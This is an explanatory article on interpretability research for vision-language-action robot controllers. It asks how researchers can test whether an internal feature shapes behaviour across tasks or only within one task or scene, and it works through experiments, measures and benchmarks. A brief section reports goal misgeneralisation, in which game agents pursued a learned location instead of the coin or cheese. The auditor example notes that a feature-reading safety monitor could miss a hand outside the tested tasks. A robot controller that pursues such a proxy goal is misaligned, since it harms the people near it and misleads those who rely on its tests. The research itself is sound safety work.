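# Telling features that drive a robot's whole policy from features that drive a single task

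## Robot controllers, tasks and internal features

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs the movements of the robot's arm. The model's policy is the rule that maps those inputs to movements, and a single policy covers every task. A task consists of one instruction, a range of starting scenes and a test of success. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting scene to success or the time limit.

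The network computes long lists of numbers between its input and output. Researchers can pick out patterns in those numbers, called features, that track things like a closing gripper or a particular object on the table. They can also change a feature's strength while the robot runs and watch what the arm does. Some features may shape the robot's movements in every task, while others may matter in only one task, or only in one scene from the training data. Someone who studies a single task cannot tell which kind a feature is, because every kind can have the same effect within that task.

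### From an instruction to a movement

OpenVLA, released in 2024, is a good controller to start with because its workings are public. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes it as the first fully open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Suppose a robot arm stands over a table with a can of soup and a basket, and the instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket".

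OpenVLA takes one camera image, 224 pixels square. Two image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors, each divide the image into 256 patches and produce one vector per patch. One encoder is better at identifying objects and the other is better at locating them. As *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains, OpenVLA joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small projector network converts the result into the format that a language model uses for words. A tokeniser splits the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words). The converted patches and the tokens then form one sequence, which goes into Llama 2, a language model that Meta trained on text.

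Llama 2 is a stack of layers. At every position in the sequence the network holds a vector, the activation, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer *k* as

$$h_k = h_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k),$$

where $h'_k$ is the vector after the attention step. Attention moves information between positions, so the position that holds the word "soup" can pick up information from the patches that show the can. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each position separately. The additions matter for everything that follows. Since each layer adds to a running total, a researcher can add a vector of her own at some layer, and the later layers will process it just as if an earlier layer had put it there.

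The network outputs a movement as seven numbers, which specify a small change in the gripper's pose. Because a language model emits tokens rather than numbers, OpenVLA's developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary (*OpenVLA*, 2024). If most sideways movements in the training data lay between −2 and +2 centimetres, one bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. The network emits seven such tokens, the arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture and the process repeats, about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports an input history length of one, meaning that the network uses only the current image.

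The controller π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, divides the work between two networks. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a backbone of 2 billion parameters, which processes the images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and a separate action expert of 300 million parameters, which generates the movements. Given a broad command, the backbone can first write out a subtask in words, for instance "pick up the plate". The action expert then produces a chunk of 50 successive actions at once. It starts from 50 actions of pure random noise and refines them in ten steps, a method called flow matching. In training, the expert receives a blend of a demonstrated chunk $a$ and random noise $\omega$,

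$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and learns to predict the direction that separates the noise from the demonstration. At run time it follows that direction from noise to a usable movement. At the 50 commands a second that Physical Intelligence's robots use, a full chunk lasts one second. Users often run only the start of a chunk before they take a new picture. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, run five steps of it.

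Within one such computation, information in π0.5 passes from the backbone to the action expert but not back. A change to the backbone's activations can therefore alter the robot's movements, but a change inside the expert can affect the backbone only by making the arm move differently, which changes the scene in the next image. OpenVLA has no such division, so a researcher looking for the part that decides what to do and the part that controls movement has to look for both in the same layers.

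Most recent designs broadly resemble π0.5. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) finds that current VLAs mainly consist of a vision-language backbone with an action head, and that most backbones have 2 to 4 billion parameters. Several interpretability studies use OpenVLA-OFT, a descendant of OpenVLA, instead of the original. OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens, and according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the same revision added action chunks.

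### Learning from demonstrations

VLAs usually learn by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the instruction and the actions. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible given what the cameras showed. In the notation of Black and colleagues, where $o_t$ is the observation at time *t*, $\ell$ the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ the chunk of actions that followed and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations, the aim is

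$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell).$$

This formula does not take into account the reason for an action. If the basket stands in the same place in every demonstration, a network that computes "carry the can to the basket" and one that computes "carry the can to this point above the table" will produce the same actions on the training data and get the same score. A trained network may well contain some of both computations.

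Training normally has two stages. The first uses a large, mixed dataset, and the second, fine-tuning, uses a smaller one from the target robot and tasks. OpenVLA's first stage used 970,000 demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Its developers made 27 passes through the data, compared with the one or two typical for language models, because performance on real robots kept rising until the network predicted more than 95% of the training action tokens correctly. So many passes could allow the network to memorise particular demonstrations. Swann and colleagues note that VLAs often lose some of their ability to follow instructions and to generalise during fine-tuning.

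Varied training data can have the opposite effect. For π0.5, 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other robots, captioned images and questions about pictures. Black and colleagues also varied the number of places that supplied the household data, from 3 to 104, and tested each version in rooms absent from its training data. Scores generally rose with the number of places, and the 104-place version did about as well as a control trained on data from the test rooms.

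One network can perform many tasks because it takes the instruction as an input. It uses the same weights to put soup in a basket and a bowl on a stove, and each demonstration of grasping can improve grasping in general. Tasks that use the same weights may still rely on different computations. A network with several billion parameters has room for one general grasping routine, a separate routine for each task, or a set of memorized movements triggered by particular scenes.

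### LIBERO and DROID

Research on features in vision-language-action models (VLAs) repeatedly uses two collections of robot tasks. They differ in almost every respect that matters for telling features that drive the whole policy from features that drive a single task.

LIBERO is a benchmark of 130 simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as a pair $(\mu_0, g)$, where $\mu_0$ is a distribution of starting states and $g$ is a goal test that returns true or false. For the soup, the test is whether the can is in the basket. Three groups of ten tasks each isolate one kind of variation. In LIBERO-Object, the robot always picks something up and puts it down, but the object changes from task to task. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, and two identical bowls differ only in their location.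 In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their arrangement stay fixed while the goal changes. For example, *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists "turn on the stove" and "put the bowl on the stove" among the instructions in this group. The remaining hundred tasks mix these variations, and ten of them, which require several steps in sequence, form a fourth test group called LIBERO-Long.

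Studies of VLAs mostly fine-tune and test on these four groups of ten tasks. The resulting training set is small. *Libra-VLA* (2026) counts 1,693 episodes and 273,465 frames at ten frames a second, or about seven and a half hours of robot motion.

DROID (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 76,000 successful demonstrations on real robots, or 350 hours, which 50 people collected over a year at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe. They all used the same model of arm but recorded in 564 scenes across 52 buildings, and rearranging the objects did not count as a new scene. The number of tasks depends on how they are counted. Khazatsky and colleagues count 86 distinct verbs in the instructions, while Swann and colleagues count 1,545 unique tasks, against 130 in LIBERO. Under either count, DROID is varied enough to be hard to memorize. When OpenVLA's developers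 added it to their training mixture, the network's accuracy on DROID's actions stayed low throughout, and they dropped the dataset for the last third of training.

In LIBERO, a researcher testing features knows where every object is, can move it by an exact distance, and can run thousands of episodes with automatic scoring. DROID covers far more varied situations in which a feature might or might not appear, but it consists of recordings, so testing how a changed feature alters behaviour in those situations requires a physical robot.

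### Features, and why single neurons will not do

Examining single neurons is rarely a good way to find a controller's working parts. A neuron is one number in one layer's vector, and it may respond strongly to two or more unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. For instance, one neuron in a robot controller might respond both to red cans and to a rotating wrist. Changing it would then disturb the controller's responses to both.

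The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. For example, a vector of two numbers can represent three features if the network assigns them directions in the plane 120 degrees apart. If the first direction lies along the first axis, the first neuron's value is 1 when the first feature is present at full strength and −0.5 when either of the others is. The second neuron's values for the three features are 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Both neurons respond to several features, but each feature still has its own direction, and the overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Real activation vectors have many more dimensions (4,096 in OpenVLA, 2,048 in π0.5's backbone and 1,024 in its action expert), and a space of that size has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions.

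On this view an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and $\alpha_i$ its strength for the input *x*. To read a feature is to estimate $\alpha_i$; to alter it is to add or subtract a multiple of $\phi_i$. The directions are not known in advance, and the most common tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Swann and colleagues used one to find, in π0.5's backbone, a feature that becomes active when the gripper is in position above an object and about to grasp it.

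Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise where features do not outnumber neurons, and that some information in networks does not lie along straight directions. They also caution that a direction that controls some behaviour may be only one of several internal mechanisms that can produce it. This caution applies especially to robots. Even if a researcher finds a direction that can produce grasping, the same network may grasp by other means in other tasks.

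### High scores and a displaced basket

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) opens with an example in which a fine-tuned VLA places a soup can in a basket on command, as in its demonstrations. When the basket is moved five centimetres to the left, the robot drops the can off the table onto the floor, even though the instruction is the same and the basket is in plain view.

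The same controllers do very well on LIBERO, the standard test. Grant and colleagues cite success rates above 90%, which roughly matches their own measurements for the stronger models. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the success rate is about 95% for OpenVLA-OFT and about 90% for π0.5, but only 67% for the much smaller SmolVLA. Other researchers have found the same brittleness when they shift objects systematically, and some models' success rates fell to zero.

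A controller can therefore score well on familiar scenes in two ways. It may locate the basket in the image and steer towards it, or it may recognise the scene and replay a movement that ends where the basket used to stand. Features found in familiar scenes are ambiguous for the same reason. If a researcher strengthens a feature and the arm moves towards the basket, the feature may represent baskets or that spot on the table.

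The ambiguity matters most for safety. Engineers have traditionally protected people from robots with collision avoidance and limits on force and speed, which apply whatever the robot is doing. Swann and colleagues argue that robots in homes also need safety behavior that depends on the meaning of the situation, such as keeping away from a hot surface or taking care with a knife. In a VLA, any such caution comes from the learned activations.

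An auditor testing a kitchen robot on twenty tasks before its sale might find a feature that becomes active whenever a person's hand enters the workspace. When she strengthens the feature, the arm keeps farther from the hand, and when she removes it, the arm passes close to the fingers. The feature seems to represent "keep clear of the hand". But the owner will also give the robot tasks she didn't test, perhaps passing a pan to someone at a stove. If the feature responds to hands and governs movement in general, her finding is some evidence about how the robot will behave there. If it depends on the tabletop and camera angle that her tasks shared, it may never become active at the stove, and a monitor that reads it would miss a hand even as the arm moved towards it.

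More behavioural tests alone cannot fully settle the matter, because there will always be requests that nobody tried. Barez and colleagues say that evidence about a network's internals is most needed for several purposes, including guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. They also warn that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another, so the auditor cannot assume that a feature she found in twenty tasks has the same effect in others. She has to test it in tasks she did not use to find it.

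## What it means for a feature to drive a policy or a single task

Before testing a feature in new tasks, an auditor has to state what she is claiming about it. For example, the claim that a feature keeps the robot's arm away from people's hands could mean that the network detects hands, that it uses the feature to avoid them, or that strengthening the feature can move the arm aside. The claim could also apply to only one kitchen or to everything an owner might ask for. These versions need different evidence, and one can be true of a feature when another is not.

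### Episode, scene, task and policy

A policy gives the probability of each action $a$ for an observation $o$ and an instruction $\ell$:

$$\pi(a \mid o, \ell).$$

*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) defines a VLA in the same way. In controllers such as π0.5, the random starting noise also makes movements vary. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), a study of three VLAs, uses the same noise for the normal and altered runs in each pair, so any difference between the two movements comes from the alteration.

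With the instruction added to LIBERO's notation, a task is the triple $(\ell, \mu_0, g)$. Altering a feature $f$ turns the policy $\pi$ into a slightly different one, $\pi_f$. The feature's effect in an episode is the difference in behaviour between $\pi$ and $\pi_f$ from the same start, and its scope is the range of situations in which that effect keeps the same character:

- **Episode.** The effect appears only when the robot retraces one recorded demonstration, or a few near-copies of it.
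- **Scene.** The effect appears in one arrangement of objects, background and cameras, whatever the instruction.
- **Task.** The effect appears under one instruction, across that task's starting scenes.
- **Policy.** The effect appears across instructions and scenes, including tasks that played no part in finding the feature.

A feature can influence many tasks without driving the whole policy if those tasks share a scene. The ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal all take place in one scene, so a feature that depends on the look of the table could influence all of them. A researcher who counted tasks would take it for a policy-level feature, even though it would stop working if the table changed.

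A policy-level claim should also be limited to tasks in which the relevant event occurs. A feature for avoiding hands has no role in an episode where no hand appears, and a grasping feature may have none while the robot pushes a drawer shut. Without this limit, almost no feature would qualify as policy-level, and the few that did would represent things like "the arm is moving".

### Why "general" does not mean "policy-level"

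Published work on VLA features mostly uses the terms "general" and "memorised" instead. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it activates across a diverse set of episodes in response to one recognisable kind of event, such as a grasp, and memorised if it responds to a specific episode, a specific scene or a narrow variant of a task. The memorised category combines three of the scopes above. Both definitions are based on when a feature is active, so they don't establish how it affects the robot's movements.

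A feature can generalise across settings and still drive only a single task. Suppose a feature controls how a robot turns knobs, and it works on gas and electric stoves, in bright and dark kitchens, and with the camera on either side. That feature isn't memorised, but if the robot uses it only when asked to turn on the stove, an auditor who studies it will learn little about how the robot will carry a pan.

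Swann and colleagues found a feature for grasping lids in the version of π0.5 that Physical Intelligence fine-tuned on DROID. It becomes active when the robot grasps a metal, glass, plastic or paper lid, and does so in many different scenes. In their sample of 2,000 episodes, it was active in 116 of the 135 whose instructions contain the word "lid" and in 336 others, including some where the robot had to open a pot. Their automatic classifier, which uses the timing and frequency of a feature's activity, labelled it memorised. They regard that as a mistake, and they are right that the feature has not stored an episode. But neither of the classifier's two labels fits a feature that covers a family of related tasks, which is broader than one instruction but much narrower than the whole policy.

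By contrast, another feature, found in the LIBERO version, is active in 73% of episodes, always within the first 20 timesteps, and seems to represent the arm's home position. Swann and colleagues consider it general after inspecting it. But a feature could signal the arm's starting pose in every task without affecting what the arm does in any of them.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, start from the robot's movements instead. They reduce the gripper's path to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to it, then treat those points as candidate events and rank features by how their activity changes around those events. They argue that seeing a feature activate in video of a grasp does not establish that it causes anything. Their method ties features more closely to behaviour, but it groups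 events separately within each task. The grouping therefore does not itself link a grasp in one task to a grasp in another, so this approach also leaves open whether a feature drives the whole policy or a single task.

### Four meanings of "drives"

In the weakest sense, "drive" means only that the network's activations contain some information, such as which object the instruction names. A researcher can test for this by training a simple predictor, called a probe, to recover the information from the activations. Even if the probe succeeds, the network's later layers may not use that information.

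Grant and colleagues found that probes could easily read the instruction from the activations of the VLAs they studied. They then gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. On LIBERO-Object, where they think the scene usually reveals the task, success fell only from 99.2% to 96.0%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, it fell from 98.8% to 12.0%. OpenVLA-OFT needed the instruction in the second group of tasks and could almost do without it in the first, a difference that a probe's accuracy would not reveal. The same limit applies to probing for a single feature, although this test changed the input rather than a feature.

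A second, stronger meaning is that the network uses the feature, so changing the feature's strength changes the robot's actions. Testing for this requires an intervention, and many promising features fail the test. Swann and colleagues report that altering features with clean, readable patterns of activity often had a small or unpredictable effect on the robot.

"Drives" can also mean that the behaviour breaks without the feature. Barez and colleagues measure this necessity as the share of performance that disappears when a researcher replaces the activations of a set of components $S$ with neutral reference values. If $M$ is a performance score, such as the success rate, and $B$ is the behaviour of interest, then

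$$\mathrm{Necessity}(S,B) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x))\big]}.$$

If removing a feature lowers success from 90% to 30%, its necessity is 1 − 30/90, or 0.67. That number means little by itself, because damage anywhere in the network might have made the robot fail. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend removing random components of the same size for comparison. If that lowers success to 75%, the random components score 0.17, and only the difference of 0.50 is evidence that the feature itself matters.

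This comparison is especially important for robots. When Jin and colleagues edited features in π0.5's action expert, performance collapsed under nearly every scoring rule they used to choose the features. A collapse that follows almost any choice of features is better evidence of the action expert's fragility than of any particular feature's role. The backbone barely responded to changes in single features, but this is also hard to interpret because another pathway may take over when one feature disappears. Barez and colleagues note that a set of components is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

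Finally, a feature may drive a behaviour in the sense that adding it produces the behaviour. When Swann and colleagues strengthened their pre-grasp feature, the robot hovered above objects instead of picking them up. This shows that the feature is sufficient while the rest of the network runs normally. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency by a stricter test, in which a researcher replaces everything *outside* the chosen components with reference values and checks how much of the behaviour survives. A single feature would hardly ever pass that test in a robot, because controlling the arm also requires information about where things are.

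A feature's scope can depend on which meaning of "drive" is used. The knob feature might rotate the wrist in any task when a researcher adds it, even though the network itself activates it only to turn on stoves. It would then count as policy-level if judged by the effects it can produce, but task-level if judged by how the network uses it.

The choice of intervention can decide which of these a researcher sees. Jin and colleagues multiply a feature's current strength $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$, which adds

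$$(\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

to the activation, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. When the feature is silent, $z_i$ is zero and nothing happens. Swann and colleagues instead add a fixed amount of the feature's direction whether or not it is active. With the first method the knob feature would affect only the stove task, and with the second it might affect all of them. Neither result would be wrong. An auditor predicting what the robot will do on its own should care more about the first, and an engineer looking for a way to control the robot should care more about the second.

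### Forty routines or one controller

A task-level explanation describes how the network performs one task. If the task involves a can and a basket, for example, the explanation covers which features respond to those objects and how those features lead to the arm's movements. A policy-level explanation describes computations that the network reuses across tasks, and how the instruction and the scene together determine the result.

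Suppose a researcher writes a correct task-level explanation of each of the forty LIBERO tasks that studies usually test. She could have described forty stored routines, or one shared controller forty times. To see why her explanations cannot settle this, let $S$ be the object that the instruction names and let $V$ be a map from each object to its current location. A shared controller computes the place to reach for as

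$$G = V(S).$$

A network with stored routines identifies task $k$ and reaches for a fixed point $c_k$. If the object is at or very near $c_k$ in every training scene for task $k$, the two networks make the same movements in those scenes. Their movements differ when an object is moved, or when an instruction names an object that used to be somewhere else.

A real controller may combine the two designs, for instance with a shared routine for grasping and a stored destination for each task, so a researcher has to ask the question separately for each part of the behaviour.

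We can decide between the rival explanations only in cases where they predict different outcomes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* provides an example with π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In the first run, an apple lies on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In a second run, the experimenters swap the objects' positions, change the instruction to "banana", or do both. They copy some of the network's activations from the second run into the first and see where the arm goes.

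If both changed, the banana is on the left in the second run, and the arm reaches left there. Copied activations that represent "banana" should now send the arm to the right, where the banana lies in the original scene. Copied activations that represent "left" should leave the movement as it was. The other two comparisons give different predictions:

| What differs in the second run | If the copied activations represent the layout | If they represent the requested object | If they represent the target location |
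|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and layout | Arm switches to the banana | Arm switches to the banana | No change |
| Instruction only | No change | Arm switches to the banana | Arm switches to the banana |
| Layout only | Arm switches to the banana | No change | Arm switches to the banana |

In every row, two of the explanations predict the same result. A researcher who ran only one comparison and saw the arm switch could not choose between those two, but each explanation predicts a different pattern across all three rows.

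The experimenters applied this test to the connections through which the backbone feeds the action expert. They measured how far the arm's planned path moved towards the other object, as a fraction of the full distance between the two paths. When the target location stayed the same, no connection or group of three neighbouring connections produced a shift above 0.022 in any of the three controllers. When the location changed, the most influential groups of three produced average shifts from just over 0.4 in MolmoAct2 to just over 0.7 in π0.5. This fits the idea that the connections carry a target location.

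Alternatively, the connections might carry both the requested object and the layout, and the action expert might combine them. Copying everything at once would then also have no effect when the target location stayed the same. To test this, the experimenters copied only the image positions, only the noun or only the text at the same layers of the backbone. With the target location unchanged, the shift was still at most 0.05, compared with 0.42 to 0.88 in the other comparisons. Earlier in the backbone, the noun's activations did determine which object the arm went for.

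This is good evidence that the three controllers combine the instruction and the scene to determine where to reach, at least when choosing between two objects. The experiment used 13 pairs of objects, two locations and only the first moment of each episode. It tested only picking things up, so it doesn't show whether the controllers use shared computations to pour, wipe or open drawers.

### Another use of "policy-level explanation"

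"Policy-level explanation" has a different meaning in explainable reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes policy-level explanations as summaries of an agent's long-term behaviour. A later survey with the same title (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain an agent's policy, one sequence of its interactions or a single action. Explanations of a policy include decision trees that imitate the agent and collections of its most critical situations.

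Such a summary could be accurate without revealing anything about how the network is organised internally. A decision tree that imitated a robot perfectly on forty tasks would be equally consistent with a network that stored forty separate routines and one that used a single shared controller. "Policy" also often covers less in that field. In the standard formulation, an agent learns to maximise one reward function, which frequently amounts to one task, so an explanation of its entire policy may be a task-level explanation in the sense used for VLAs.

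### What a claim needs in order to generalise

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set a standard for claims about what happens inside networks. They wrote it for language models, but it transfers easily to robots. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. The question on the lowest rung is whether two things occur together. On the middle rung, it is whether changing the first changes the second, and on the highest, whether a change would have altered the outcome in a particular past case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

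The ladder helps sort the four meanings of "drives". Probes belong on the lowest rung, interventions belong on the middle one, and necessity can belong on either of the upper two. An average drop in success over many episodes is a middle-rung result, while the claim that the robot would have hit someone's hand in *this* episode without the feature belongs on the highest rung. Joshi and colleagues consider claims of this highest-rung kind largely unverifiable without controlled conditions. A simulator comes closer to providing those conditions than most settings do, because a researcher can restore the starting scene, reuse the same noise and rerun the episode with the feature removed.

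Climbing the ladder does not widen a claim's scope, however. Under Joshi and colleagues' standard, an auditor who wants to extend her finding about hands beyond the twenty tasks she tested has to specify several things:

- the quantity she wants to know, such as the average change in the arm's distance from the hand over all household tasks;
- the kind of intervention, since adding a feature and removing it can give different answers;
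- the other explanations that her evidence fails to exclude, for example that the feature responds to skin-coloured objects near the edge of the table;
- the reasons to expect the same effect elsewhere, such as evidence that it does not depend on the camera angle.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. They compare it to a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, if a feature may represent either the basket or its usual place, moving the basket can show which.

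In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the methods supported. A common cause was a verb such as "encodes", which suggests a causal role that the experiment had not tested. They would call a direction that reliably changes behaviour a "control handle". Before calling it a variable that the network itself computes with, they would want evidence that changing it works across different kinds of data, affects little else and combines properly with other changes.

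Other researchers are more pragmatic and consider a method proven if it works on well-chosen test problems. This seems right for a factory robot that repeats one task, because a feature that reliably slows the arm in that task is useful even if it does nothing in any other. But a household robot's test tasks are valuable only as stand-ins for whatever its owner will ask it to do. Joshi and colleagues make the more general point that success on a test problem supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use.

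### Measuring breadth and agreement

A small example shows how a table of effects can separate the cases. Its numbers and two measures are invented.

Suppose a researcher strengthens a feature in four tasks and records how far the gripper moves towards the object that the instruction names, as a fraction of the distance between them. She repeats the test with a random direction of equal size and subtracts that result. The remainder, $e_i$, is the feature's effect in task $i$. A negative value means that the gripper moved away from the object. For $n$ tasks, she calculates

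$$\text{breadth} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |e_i|\right)^2}{n \sum_i e_i^2}, \qquad \text{sign agreement} = \frac{\left|\sum_i e_i\right|}{\sum_i |e_i|}.$$

Breadth is 1 when the effect is equally large in every task and $1/n$ when it occurs in only one. Sign agreement is 1 when all the effects point the same way and 0 when they cancel out.

| Feature | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Breadth | Sign agreement |
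|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |

Feature A's absolute effects add up to 2.2 and its squared effects to 1.22, so its breadth is 4.84/4.88, or 0.99. It behaves like a policy-level feature in these four tasks. Feature B has the largest single effect in the table, so a researcher who studied only task 1 would think it more important than feature A. Feature B behaves like a task-level feature, or a narrower one if its effect depends on one scene within task 1.

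Feature C affects all four tasks but does not have a single meaning by this measurement. Perhaps it moves the arm to the left, and the object was on the left in tasks 1 and 2 and on the right in the others. If so, measuring leftward movement instead would give all four effects the same sign. A low agreement score can therefore mean either that the feature does different things in different tasks or that the researcher has mislabeled it.

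High scores can also mislead. A feature with an effect of 0.02 in all four tasks would score 1 on both breadth and agreement, though 0.02 might be just noise, so the table has to show the effects and their uncertainty. Success rates would be a poor choice for $e$ because a change that disabled the arm would lower success in every task and also score 1 on both measures. Instead, $e$ has to measure the particular behaviour that the feature is supposed to control.

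Breadth is close to the reverse of the specificity score in Barez and colleagues' framework. That score divides a component's effect on one behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If each task counts as a behaviour, feature B scores 1 for task 1, while feature A scores 0.6/2.2, or 0.27. Someone looking for the mechanism behind a single task would prefer B, while an auditor who has to predict behaviour in new tasks would prefer A.

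### Scope as a matter of degree

Scope comes in degrees and depends on which tasks a researcher picks. Swann and colleagues place features on a spectrum. One of their DROID features responds most strongly to grasping chess pieces in a particular office, and more weakly to chess boards in unrelated scenes, so it falls somewhere between a scene feature and a task feature.

The choice of tasks can also change a feature's breadth, even if the network stays the same. Suppose the knob feature has an effect of 0.9 in every task that involves a knob and none elsewhere. If one of four tasks involves a knob, the feature's breadth is 0.25. If three do, it is 0.75. No natural way of counting tasks would prevent this, because "pick up the soup" and "pick up the milk" could be two tasks or two versions of one.

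The objection is right that the distinction is a matter of degree, but this matters less than it seems to, because features A and B differ greatly on the same four tasks, whatever we call the difference. The dependence on the task set is a more serious problem. A researcher can limit it by fixing the list of tasks before measuring any effects, keeping some tasks out of the search for features, and including tasks for which the rival explanations imply different results.

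One task can show that a claim is too broad, but no finite list of tasks can show that a feature works the same way in everything a robot might be asked to do. "Policy-level" should therefore always refer to a stated range of tasks. No particular value of breadth makes a feature policy-level, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds of this kind can be arbitrary. The breadth needed depends on the use. A monitor that warns of nearby hands has to work in almost any task where a hand could appear, while a feature for adjusting the robot's grip may be useful even if it works only on lids.

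## Choosing tasks and scenes that can tell the two apart

After an auditor states a claim about a feature, she has to pick tasks that can test it. Familiar scenes cannot separate the basket from its usual spot on the table, and running more tasks of the same kind will not help, because the basket is in that spot each time.

### The coin and the cheese

Researchers saw this problem in game-playing agents before they saw it in robots. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles, but it used its skills to reach a place instead of the coin. They call this failure goal misgeneralisation. It became much rarer when a small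 share of the training levels had the coin in a random position.

Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked inside a similar agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner. The network had eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that tracked the cheese, and the researchers could partly control where the agent went by altering them. So an agent that ran to the corner might still have detected the cheese.

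Since then the same question has moved to VLAs, where the instruction is a further possible cue, besides the object and its place.

### How LIBERO ties objects to places

Many of these cues occur together in LIBERO. Swann and colleagues count only about 20 visual environments across the 40 tasks that studies usually test. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial share one base scene, and so do the ten in LIBERO-Object.

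Objects also barely move between episodes. In an example scene file that Liu and colleagues print, the bowl can start anywhere in a square 0.05 units wide, and the cabinet in one of 0.02. The simulator measures length in metres, so a robot that always reached for the centre of the bowl's square would never miss by more than 2.5 centimetres along either side. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, express the same complaint formally. Let $\ell$ again be the instruction, $\mathcal{W}$ the background and lighting, $\mathcal{O}$ the objects and $G$ the test of success. With a prime for the test version of a training task, the standard LIBERO evaluation has

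$$\ell' = \ell, \qquad \mathcal{W}' = \mathcal{W}, \qquad \mathcal{O}' = \mathcal{O}, \qquad G' = G,$$

and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

The LIBERO task groups separate some cues but not others. In LIBERO-Goal, only the instruction specifies the task, but the stove never moves, so "go to the stove" cannot be distinguished from "go to the back of the table". In LIBERO-Object, according to *SemanticVLA* (2025), the positions stay constant while the kinds of object change, so a memorized reaching motion could succeed with many different groceries. LIBERO-Spatial varies the bowl's location, but the instruction describes that location, so the wording and the location change together.

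### Crossing the factors

A researcher can break these coincidences on purpose. Suppose that in the training scenes the milk always stands on the left and the soup on the right, and that a feature is stronger when the robot has to fetch the milk. Let $O$ be +1 for milk and −1 for soup, and let $P$ be +1 for left and −1 for right. Measured from its average, the feature's strength is

$$y = b_O\,O + b_P\,P.$$

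In the familiar scenes $O$ and $P$ are always equal, so the researcher can measure only the sum $b_O + b_P$. Suppose the sum is 0.8 (the numbers here are invented). The researcher then swaps the two items and asks for the milk again. Now $O$ is +1 and $P$ is −1, so the same measurement gives $b_O - b_P$. If the result is −0.6, then $b_O$ is 0.1 and $b_P$ is 0.7, and the feature depends mostly on the place.

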